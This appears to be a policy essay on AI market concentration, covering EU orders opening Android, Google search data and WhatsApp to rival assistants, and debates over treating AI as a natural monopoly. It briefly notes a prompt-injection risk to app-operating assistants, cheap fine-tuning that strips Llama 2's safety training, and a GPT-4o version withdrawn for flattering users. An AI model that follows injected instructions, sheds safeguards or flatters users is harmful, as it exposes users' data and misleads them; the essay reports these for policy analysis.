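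None of the 22 services the Commission designated in September 2023 was a cloud service or a virtual assistant. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers despite missing the thresholds, and said it hoped to finish in about a year. Cloud companies sell mainly to businesses, so they can miss the threshold of 45 million users even if much of the economy depends on them.

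The thresholds are also a poor fit for AI developers. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and investors value the company at far more than €75 billion. But the feature only launched in October 2024, so it could not have three years of user numbers that high by the end of 2026. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and might never reach 45 million users, however good its models are. So far the DMA has affected AI mainly through older products that AI companies need access to, such as phone software and search engines.

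### Rival assistants on Android

About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have Android phones. They could install ChatGPT or Claude, but Google let only its own assistant, Gemini, use many of the functions that make an assistant useful. For example, only Gemini could carry out a task inside other apps while the user did something else.

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies the same access to its operating system as its own services get, free of charge. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what that meant for AI, and on 16 July it issued a binding decision covering 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes. Rival assistants will be able to:

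- start when the user says a wake word or holds down the home button, even if the screen is off;
- read what is on the screen, where the phone is and what other apps have stored, if the user agrees;
- operate other apps, for example by opening a shopping list in a hidden window and ordering each item from a supermarket;
- run their own models on the phone, or call Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device model, with the same performance as Google's apps get.

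Google has until 1 August 2027 to provide most of this, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If Google adds a function to any of these features, it must make that function available to rivals as soon as Gemini gets it.

Google responded that Android is already open and that the orders would weaken privacy and create security risks, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). By the end of September, it had challenged this decision and the one on search data at the General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The deadlines still apply because an appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it.

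The security objection is serious because an assistant that reads the screen and operates apps may encounter a message written to trick it into sending someone the user's passwords. But Gemini can be tricked too, so this is a reason to check every assistant rather than to give only Google's access. The Commission took roughly that position. Users must consent, and for the five most sensitive features, including the one that operates other apps, Google may require rivals to meet objective security and privacy standards. Independent certifiers will assess applicants along with Google and must decide within four weeks. The weakness is that developers update their models often, so a certificate issued in May may be a poor guide to the assistant people are using in September.

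The DMA may also delay new products. In June 2026, Apple blamed it for holding up a new AI version of Siri in the EU, and the Commission rejected the accusation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. If Apple is right, the law limits what AI on phones in the EU can do, but only unintentionally and until Apple decides to release the new Siri there.

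### Google's search data

The other July decision deals with search data. Article 6(11) of the DMA has required Google to share ranking, query, click and view data in the EU since March 2024. Judge Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data in the US.

Google's first offer of search data was nearly useless. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data, it removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries, excluded AI chatbots, and attracted few takers. The new decision makes chatbots eligible if they offer web search. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of business there or, if it is newer, over €50 million in investment. Successful applicants can receive data for up to five years.

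Most of the debate has been about privacy. In 2006 AOL released search records without names, and journalists identified some users by reading one person's searches in sequence. The Commission's method therefore breaks up the sequences. Google must remove usernames and exact times, and it may keep at most three related queries together. It must delete queries containing rare terms, such as street addresses or full names. Every remaining query must come from a group of at least 1,000 users who share the same location, language and type of device.

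The Commission raised the minimum group size from 50 in its draft to 1,000 in the final rule. In a hypothetical case where 400 people on a small island search in Maltese on tablets, the draft would have let Google list their queries under the island's name. Under the final rule, Google must use a larger area, perhaps the whole of Malta, or leave the queries out. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, the new figure is much easier to defend.

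Google maintained that the Commission's approach "fails to protect Europeans' privacy", a statement quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*. The reply, summarized in the article's title, is that a unique query does not necessarily identify the person who typed it. Only one person may ever have typed "quiet campsite for nervous greyhound", but the words do not reveal who it was. Some risk remains, since even a query made up of common words can reveal who typed it to a reader who knows that person. The Commission tries to address that risk through contracts that require yearly audits and make recipients keep the data separate from their other data.

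Other critics think the filters remove too much. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argues that anonymisation reduces the value of the data, especially by deleting rare queries. A small search engine probably needs those most, because it can learn to answer common ones from its own users. Making the data safer therefore also makes it less useful for competing with Google, so the Commission has to balance privacy against competition.

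The pricing rule may cause more trouble than the privacy rules. Google can normally charge only the cost of sharing the data plus a modest return on capital. This keeps the data affordable but, as noted in Wolters Kluwer's article on the decision, leaves Google with little income from sharing and a good reason to delay it or degrade the data. Google must start sharing in January 2027.

The most important part of the decision for AI capability is that recipients may use the data to improve search but not to train general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, for example, could use it to choose better web pages for ChatGPT to consult, but not to train the next GPT. Google does not have to share its algorithms.

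#### Free riding

Both decisions face an efficiency objection. ITIF, an American technology think tank, complained in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026) that the draft on search data encouraged free riding. It argued that the Commission should protect competitors that are already as efficient as Google, not raise rivals to Google's level. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported sharing because it lowers the barriers that Google's scale creates for everyone else. If a rival needs Google's volume of queries to become as efficient as Google, no equally efficient rival will emerge without access to that data.

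I would expect free riding to matter more for Android than for search, although ITIF's comments were about search.

Google's search algorithms stay secret, so improving them still gives Google an edge. But on Android, Gemini's rivals get each new function on the same day Gemini does, so Google has less reason to build new ones.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp dispute also began with a platform's owner favouring its own assistant, but the authorities used ordinary competition law. Businesses use a programming interface to exchange messages with customers on WhatsApp. AI developers also used it to let people message a chatbot as they would any other contact. On 15 October 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface, which left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

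Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened the case to cover Meta's ban on rival chatbots and imposed interim measures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In March 2026, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered as bad as the ban. In May, Meta offered rivals one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

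On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days. Such an interim order requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission had issued only one other under its current powers, against the chip maker Broadcom. The order against Meta lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029 (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

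Meta's defence was more about load and cost than about privacy. It argued that technical pressures justified the ban, that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta also said that a small French bakery paying to take croissant orders would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI", as PYMNTS reported in May. That complaint is partly fair, because a fee that just covered Meta's costs would not have excluded anyone, and the Commission allows Google to charge one for search data. But the order also protects companies much smaller than OpenAI, such as the developer of the assistant Poke, which had complained to the Commission.

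The legal question is whether rivals need WhatsApp. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* raises the *IMS Health* case (2004), in which the EU's highest court said that a dominant firm must license its property only if, among other things, rivals cannot do without it. ChatGPT has around a billion users and plainly can do without WhatsApp. But in 2025 the same court ruled in a case about Google's Android Auto that access need not be indispensable if the firm built its platform for others to use as well. The Commission's description of WhatsApp's interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties" fits that ruling closely. Meta appealed the interim order in August 2026 (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*), and the main investigation is still open.

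Older antitrust law worked faster than the DMA in these cases. Meta's rivals got an order within eight months of the ban. Google's duty to open Android took effect in March 2024, but most of the AI features are not due until August 2027, 41 months later. Although the DMA requires no proof of harm, it can still be slow when someone has to work out what it requires of a complicated product.

### What access does to capability

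Suppose Gemini can complete 80 of 100 everyday tasks on an Android phone, while a rival with a better model completes only 30 because it cannot operate other apps. Once Google opens the features, the rival completes 85. These invented numbers illustrate three effects of the Android order. The gap between the assistants shrinks from 50 tasks to 5. Gemini can still do everything it could before, and Google is free to improve it. The most capable assistant on the phone now completes 85 tasks instead of 80.

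The mandate spreads AI capability across companies without capping it. People who worry about one company getting far ahead might welcome the smaller gap. But the mandate also gives slightly more reason to worry about what the best system can do, because the same model can now read messages and place orders.

The order could also widen the leading developer's advantage. The rivals best placed to use Android's features include OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have some of the strongest models. If either is ahead of Google in training, better access to phones will bring it more users and more revenue to spend on chips. Easier switching has a similar effect because customers tend to move to the best model. This keeps pressure on a complacent leader but doesn't help developers with worse models.

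Neither Google decision reduces anyone's compute. Google and Meta would each have the same chips, researchers and models after complying as before.

### Connecting products, moving data and opening models

People use "interoperability" for several different obligations. For example, *AI and Market Concentration*, by von Thun, Radsch and Nie, calls for interoperability between foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. That could mean a duty to let products connect, to let users take their data elsewhere, or to give rivals the model itself.

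| Duty | What the other company gets | Example | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting products | A working connection | Android features, WhatsApp's interface | Yes, by closing the connection |
| Moving a user's data | A copy of one user's records | Chat history moved to a new assistant | Partly, if the user asks for deletion |
| Opening a model | Its weights, or its outputs as training material | The DMA decisions on Google require neither | No |

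Data portability mainly makes it easier to switch. Suppose someone has spent months telling an AI assistant about her work, and a different assistant would be worth €36 a year more to her. She stays if she would pay €50 to avoid the effort of starting again, but leaves if transferring her history reduces that amount to €10. The DMA and EU privacy law both give users rights to transfer their data, and from January 2027 another EU law, the Data Act, bans fees for switching cloud provider. None of this changes what either assistant's model can do, though the new assistant will have more information about her.

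The search data order does not fit neatly into the table. It gives rivals records of how millions of people used Google's search engine, which is more than a connection or one user's file. But it does not give them a model, and the ban on using the data to train general-purpose AI limits how far it can help them build one.

Opening a model transfers capability directly, unlike the free licences to Bell's patents. It also raises a safety concern that hardly applies to the other two duties. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it loses these controls once another company has the weights. The recipient can also remove the model's safeguards through further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama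 2-Chat 70B*). If thieves then copy the weights from the recipient, no regulator can recall the copies.

A duty to let rivals train on a model's outputs is less drastic, because the developer still decides which questions its model answers. But DeepSeek's small distilled models showed that a model can gain considerable skill from another model's answers alone, and the new model won't necessarily refuse the requests that the original refuses.

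The objection is weaker if similar weights are already public. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models, so forcing a developer to release a model that old would add little danger. Forcing it to release its newest model would remove the months in which others can prepare for what that model can do. A regulator could limit the release to a few vetted companies, as the Commission does with search data. But the Commission can stop the supply of search data, which loses much of its value with age, while a company that has received a model's weights can keep using them as long as it has chips to run them.

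## The proposal to regulate AI as a natural monopoly, and the efficiency reply

The Digital Markets Act makes large platforms open up to rivals. Governments have often gone further with railways, water and electricity, accepting a single company in each area but regulating its prices and requiring it to serve all customers. The usual justification is that these are natural monopolies, markets that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more.

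Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose applying the law of railways and utilities to AI. The main reply is that the industry is already efficient, because prices keep falling and newcomers keep catching up.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

The technical name for the cost condition is subadditivity. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, costs are subadditive when

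C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the total between two firms.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and then $10 million on computing for every billion questions it answers. If customers have 100 billion questions, one developer can answer them all for $2 billion. Two developers that each answer half the questions would spend $1.5 billion apiece, or $3 billion in total, because each has to train its own model.

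A second developer always adds the cost of one training run, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the market grows. With 1,000 billion questions, one developer would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion. The market still fits the definition of a natural monopoly, but many customers would pay 9 percent more to have a choice of supplier.

Competition in such a market may not last. Two developers with identical models would undercut each other until they charged little more than the cost of answering queries, and neither would recover its $1 billion. One would eventually leave the market, and the survivor could raise its prices. Utility regulation is meant to preserve the saving that comes from having a single supplier while preventing the high prices.

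Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that some machine-learning systems have the cost structure of a natural monopoly. McNish (2026) complains that economists have narrowed the theory until natural monopoly became "a unicorn", something they can describe but never find. McNish proposes a five-part test for deciding which services to regulate as natural monopolies.

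### The case, layer by layer

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer. When they wrote, Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of sales of the processors used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, and Samsung was the only other company that could make comparably small chips. Both manufacturers depended on machines costing up to $200 million each from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML.

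In cloud computing, Amazon had over 30 percent of the market, Microsoft about 20 percent and Google somewhat less. Data centres cost too much for most newcomers, and customers find it hard to leave because their engineers learn one provider's system and some providers charge for moving data out. Some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch.

For models, the argument is that training is expensive, each answer costs little to produce, and user data creates a feedback loop like the one Judge Mehta found in Google's search business. Narechania writes that a developer that keeps learning this way "may gain an insurmountable lead". He and Sitaraman expect only one or a few large models to survive for each type of use.

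The market for applications looks much more competitive, since companies constantly launch new ones. But most applications run on another company's model and cloud, and that company may sell a competing application. It can copy a successful idea or give its own product better terms.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that freely available models will solve these problems. Such models still need chips and cloud computing to run, and a large company may release one for its own benefit. Google, for example, gave away Android and gained a huge supply of apps for its platform.

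The evidence for the proposal is strongest for chips and cloud computing, where it consists of actual market shares. For models, it is mostly a theoretical prediction made before DeepSeek released V3.

### The remedies they propose

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to antitrust lawsuits, which they expect to take too long. The Google cases have since supported that expectation. Their model for structural separation is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods made by companies they partly owned. They think such a rule is easier to enforce than a duty to treat everyone equally, because an official only has to check what a company owns.

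| Remedy | How it would apply to AI | Likely effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Cloud companies could not own models or applications | Google would have to split its cloud from its models; OpenAI and Anthropic would change little |
| Equal access and price regulation | Chip, cloud and model companies would serve all customers on the same published terms | Smaller developers would get chips more easily |
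| Interoperability | Customers could switch clouds easily, and developers would share what their models learn from use | Followers would improve, and leaders would lose an exclusive source of data |
| Industrial policy | Chip subsidies would favour new manufacturers | The world would have more chips |
| Public options | Governments would offer computing power and data | Universities and start-ups could train more models |
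| Cooperative ownership | Users would own and govern a cloud service or model | Control would change, but the system would not |

None of these remedies would stop a leading developer from training a better model. After a separation, Google's model business could still rent chips from the cloud business, as Anthropic already does. The other proposals would mostly help more organisations develop or use capable systems.

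### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, respond only to the argument about general-purpose models. They set aside chips and cloud computing, which they agree are more concentrated markets, so their reply leaves the best-supported part of the natural-monopoly case unanswered.

#### Fast following

Their main argument is that fast following, which means matching a leader's earlier model some months later at much lower cost, should continue for two reasons. Training methods improve so quickly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Models also improve slowly as compute increases, so a developer that accepts a slightly worse model can save a lot of money. They point out that if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, railway companies would not have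 kept their monopolies for long.

GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and was the best language model of 2023. DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, was considerably better and cost just over $5 million. Prices fell as well. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and, in August 2025, $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. Goldstein and Salib count this as an eightfold fall in about eight months, but the fall was faster than that, because Epoch AI dates o3's release to April.

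These figures cover 2023 to 2025, and they support a weaker claim than Goldstein and Salib's, which is that a model as good as the leader's costs little to train six months later. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 in December 2024, so developers took 21 months to achieve the twentyfold saving. V3's $5 million also excludes the cost of the earlier research that made it so cheap to train. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now train a similar model for about $5 million.

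At their own rate of improvement, waiting six months saves only about 41 percent:

2^(−6/8) ≈ 0.59

If the follower also accepts a loss 5 percent higher than the leader's, it needs about 38 percent of the compute under the scaling relation, with its exponent of 0.05. Together, the two savings reduce the cost to 0.59 × 0.38, or about 22 percent of what the leader spent. If the leader spent $4 billion, the follower still needs almost $900 million, though it may be able to reduce this further by training its model on the leader's outputs.

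#### Training costs and sales

Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They put GPT-5's training at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of answering users at about $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. On those figures, one developer could serve the customers for $6 billion, and two could for $7 billion. Costs are still subadditive, but competition would raise them by only a sixth.

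One argument against treating AI as a natural monopoly is based on a comparison with a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory is at full capacity, a new company may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the existing owner. The comparison doesn't work well for AI, because a developer that needs more capacity can buy chips and copy its model onto them, while a new competitor has to buy chips and train a model. A better argument is that customers may want variety. Some people may like Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics and pay for both, in which case the second training run was not wasted.

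#### Reinforcement learning in place of user data

They think the feedback loop from user data has mostly stopped mattering. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This requires good problems and virtual environments for the models to practise in, and chat records help little. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people.

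Other evidence supports the efficiency reply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around when reinforcement learning and reasoning models spread, although one of its four measures showed no change. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also calls regulators' fears about data overstated. Search is different because a search engine has to learn what people want to click on.

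But reinforcement learning creates a different barrier. Developers need engineers to build the environments, and they need chips to run models in them. The leading developers have more of both. User data could also become important again as AI agents do longer jobs for customers, because records of which jobs succeeded would be useful for training. Goldstein and Salib accept that something like this could happen, for example if a model learned electrical work by directing a human electrician, but they think current evidence for it is weak.

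#### Paying for innovation

Their last argument is that some market power may be good for customers in the long run. It draws on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In their best-known model, a successful inventor earns monopoly profits until someone invents something better. In a simple version, the invention is worth

V = π / (r + λ)

where π is the yearly profit, *r* is the interest rate and λ is the number of times a year that a better product is expected to replace it.

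Suppose a leading model earns $10 billion a year and the interest rate is 10 percent. If the lead lasts six months on average, λ is 2 and the model is worth 10 / 2.1, or about $4.8 billion. If followers catch up in four months, λ is 3 and the value falls to $3.2 billion. At that value, a developer would have no reason to spend $4 billion on training. The profits are invented, but the example shows that fast following lowers prices and also reduces the reward for being first.

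Goldstein and Salib think the current market, with about four leading developers and many followers close behind, may be near the best compromise. The idea of a best compromise comes from research by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues, who found in 2005 that British industries innovated most at intermediate levels of competition. Their finding is an average over many industries, so we can't tell from it whether AI has too much competition or too little.

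They recommend doing "nothing, at least for now". They object most to price and quality regulation, because officials would have to decide which improvements to pay for when even experts disagree about where AI research should go. They would rather let many companies make bets, even though most will fail. They also expect state-funded developers to struggle to get the same scarce engineers and chips, and they see little point in distributing profits to users while companies spend everything on research.

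The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Goldstein and Salib accept that Narechania and Sitaraman's other proposals aim to increase competition and fit their own analysis better than price regulation does. Equal access to chips and cloud services would let more companies bet on AI research. The two sides disagree mainly over price regulation and whether governments should act now.

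### How far behind the followers are in 2026

The most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's index of general capability. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Open-weight models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic jobs that made Anthropic rich.

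The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute found four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An online analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, since private tests are harder to train for.

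Goldstein and Salib's estimate of six months is therefore still about right, but AI now progresses much more in that time. When METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025, it found that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every seven months. METR now estimates that it doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's at each pace.

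| Doubling time | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |

If the leader's model can finish tasks that take 27 hours, a model seven months behind can finish tasks that take about 7 hours. This calculation is rough because the lags come from other tests. It also compares only public models, so a developer that keeps its best model for internal use is further ahead than these estimates suggest.

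Training costs have risen too, though developers rarely publish them. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a growth rate in spending of about 3.1 times a year. If that trend continued, a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030.

Revenue has grown as well. Anthropic's revenue was about $16 billion a quarter, well above its computing bill of almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That bill includes the cost of serving customers, so Anthropic can probably afford its training runs. This supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that the market is large enough to pay for them. The figures are less encouraging for a new company, which would have to pay for a competitive model before it had any customers.

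### Whether a lead can compound

Korinek and Vipra wrote their paper when AI companies were competing fiercely. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three 17 months after Elon Musk founded it. They still thought the market might tip, meaning that one or a few firms could come to dominate it, as happened with online platforms. Platform markets also began with many loss-making entrants, most of which eventually gave up.

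The number of developers that can survive depends on how fast costs grow compared with sales:

*n* = *m* × *R* / *F*

The market can support at most *mR/F* developers, where *R* is the whole market's yearly revenue, *m* is the share left after the cost of serving customers, and *F* is what each developer must spend on research and training to keep up. With revenue of $200 billion, half of it left after serving customers, and $20 billion of spending per developer, the market can support five developers. If revenue doubles and the required spending triples, it can support only three. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether revenue or required spending would grow faster, but they saw the departures of the teams at Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as a sign of the pressure on developers.

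They agree with Goldstein and Salib that user data is not the main source of better models. They worry more about an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models can do research faster and so build even better models.

How this affects fast following depends on what followers can copy. Suppose a developer's rate of progress depends only on the level its models have reached:

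d*p*/d*t* = *f*(*p*)

A follower that obeys the same rule but starts four months later will always be four months behind. The feedback loop alone does not lengthen the delay, but the gap in capability is roughly the delay multiplied by the speed of progress. If AI makes everyone's research three times as fast, a four-month delay produces as large a gap as a twelve-month delay used to. Followers could keep copying the leader with the same delay while the gap in capability kept growing.

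The delay would grow if the leader had something that followers could not get, such as far more chips or a secret method. It would shrink if followers learned from the leader's outputs, published papers or former employees. The leader can cut off some of this help. Most developers used to publish their methods but have largely stopped, as Korinek and Vipra note.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback loop has started. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude could lead more of the work without making it faster.

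METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) uses published figures to calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This fits poorly with Goldstein and Salib's theory that followers will stay close because extra compute brings diminishing gains, which implies that OpenAI's progress should have slowed. If better methods explain the change, followers will have to discover or copy those methods, because buying chips will not be enough. The figures cover only OpenAI, though, and its competitors may have made similar advances.

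So far, no leading AI company has pulled far ahead of the others. OpenAI made seven of the nine models that set records on Epoch AI's index between March 2025 and March 2026, and Google DeepMind made the other two. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. A runaway lead should have prevented such changes. But these companies all have a great deal of compute and similar internal tools, so their closeness is weak evidence of whether a smaller developer could keep up.

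To counter the feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest making developers disclose more about how they build their models and giving outsiders quick access to the most capable ones. These measures would directly reduce the delay, but they would also spread dangerous capabilities faster, which is why Korinek and Vipra warn about safety.

### Competitive prices and concentrated capability

Goldstein and Salib reasonably use falling prices as evidence against monopoly, but competitive prices do not show that many developers have the same capability.

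Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, a standard economic model in which firms selling the same product undercut each other until price equals the cost of one more unit. Two firms are enough for this to happen, so a price close to cost shows that at least two companies can do a job, but not how many can. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft, and the price war began soon afterwards.

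Prices also reflect only the models that developers choose to sell. Suppose six developers sell models that can finish 10-hour tasks, and competition pushes the price down to cost. One of them also has a model that can finish 40-hour tasks, which it uses only for its own research. Customers and an antitrust agency looking at prices would both see a competitive market, even though one developer has a capability that nobody else has.

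Popular leaderboards can hide such differences as well. Korinek and Vipra used one in which people compare two models' answers to an ordinary request. The score difference Δ gives the chance that the higher-rated model wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In September 2024, the first- and fifth-ranked models were 50 points apart, which means the better one won about 57 percent of the time. They were close substitutes for everyday questions. They could have differed far more on problems that only one of them could solve, because few users ask such questions and the scores would barely reflect the difference.

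Goldstein and Salib observe that developers can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that the best closed models can do and no open-weight model can. This set of tasks is small and temporary for customers, but it is the entire concern for someone worried about one developer getting too far ahead, because it includes the newest abilities to find software flaws or automate research.

Goldstein and Salib also describe a possible world in 2045 where AI companies are enormously powerful even though competition works well. Four companies have automated about 6 percent of the world economy, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition keeps their profit margins at 1 percent, so customers get nearly all of the benefit, yet four boards control the systems that do this work. Goldstein and Salib want governments to regulate AI's dangers by other means, so their paper argues against using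 antitrust law for this purpose but leaves open whether some other law should limit capability.

### Rivalry with China and the cost of safety

Large technology companies have long argued that a break-up would help China. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, including the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". AI developers can make the argument with more force, because governments expect AI to matter in war and espionage.

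The lags give some idea of how strong this argument is. At the growth rate of computing capacity used in the Bell comparison, splitting a developer in two would set each half back by about seven months. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by roughly four to seven months. Splitting all the leading American developers could therefore erase most or all of the country's lead, but if courts split only one, the others would stay ahead. Rules on equal access or switching between clouds would cause little delay, so the argument is weak against them.

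Narechania and Sitaraman reply that concentration is itself a danger to national security. A military that depends on one model is exposed to all of its mistakes and has no alternative if the supplier fails or raises its price. They also expect less competition to reduce innovation. That claim is harder to defend for models, where the leaders have innovated quickly, than for chips, where a war over Taiwan could stop most of the supply.

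The China defence is also hard to reconcile with the argument from fast following, because many of the companies that keep American developers' prices down are Chinese. If, for security reasons, Congress barred businesses from using Chinese models, the leading American developers would face less competition, and Goldstein and Salib's case for leaving them alone would be weaker.

Developers also say that competition makes it harder to be careful. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that a race late in the development of AI might leave too little time for safety precautions. Korinek and Vipra share the concern that competitors may skimp on safety, and think preventing serious harm would have to come before keeping the market competitive. A developer with comfortable profits can spend another month testing a model, which one about to lose its customers may be unwilling to do.

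A monopolist could use its profits to pay for caution, but it could also spend them on more chips or pay them to shareholders, and customers could not switch to a more careful developer. Governments can instead require every developer to do the same safety work, so that none gains an advantage by skipping it.

Such a requirement would make the market more like a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib's figures are $1 billion for training a model and $5 billion for answering all users, so two developers would together spend 17 percent more than one. If each also had to spend $1 billion on safety before releasing a model, one developer would spend $7 billion and two would spend $9 billion, or 29 percent more. Governments could limit the difference by paying for tests that all developers can use, so that each doesn't have to build its own.

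## Bills to restructure industries without proof of wrongdoing, from 1968 to 2026

US law lets a firm keep a monopoly won with a better product, so anyone who wants to break up AI developers for their size alone needs a new statute. Half a century ago, Congress had two chances to pass such a statute. Both proposals provided for no-fault restructuring, which means breaking up or separating firms because of market structure, without proof that anyone broke the law. In 2026, members of Congress drafted new no-fault proposals for AI.

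### The Neal and Hart plans

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked a group of lawyers and economists to review antitrust policy. Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago Law School, led the group, and its members included William Baxter, who later settled the AT&T case. In July 1968 the group proposed a Concentrated Industries Act. They thought a few big sellers could keep prices high without an agreement, because each knew the others would match a price cut. Under existing law, the government could not act against such firms if they had neither conspired nor excluded anyone.

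The act would have covered markets with annual sales above $500 million in which four or fewer firms had held at least 70 percent of sales in at least seven of the past ten years. It excluded shrinking markets and those where the leading firms were losing much of their share. A court would have ordered each firm with 15 percent or more of a covered market to cut its share to 12 percent. A firm could have avoided a particular step, such as selling a factory, by proving that the step would cause a substantial loss of economies of scale, the savings from operating at a larger size.

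Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025 give an idea of what this would mean for AI, although the act measured market share by sales. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had 90 percent of the five companies' total, and each had more than 15 percent. To bring them under 12 percent, a court would have to split OpenAI and Google DeepMind into three companies each, and Anthropic and Meta into two each. Including SpaceXAI, there would then be 11 developers, and the HHI would fall from about 2,220 to about 910. But the act would not apply yet. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a market for AI assistants could not have the required seven years of high concentration until about 2030.

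Senator Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, was less patient. He introduced the Industrial Reorganization Act in 1972 and again in 1973. It presumed that a company had monopoly power in any of these situations:

- Four or fewer companies made at least half of the sales in a market in any one of the last three years.
- The company earned more than 15 percent a year on its net worth, after tax, for five years in a row out of the last seven.
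- Two or more companies in the market had not competed substantially on price for three years in a row out of the last five.

Under Hart's bill, a company could keep its position if that position rested solely on the lawful use of valid patents, or if a break-up would cause a loss of substantial economies. The bill set no target market share. A new commission would have spent up to 15 years studying seven industries, including cars, steel, energy and computers, and a special court would have heard its cases. The bill's market-share test would cover AI developers today, because one year of high concentration is enough to meet it.

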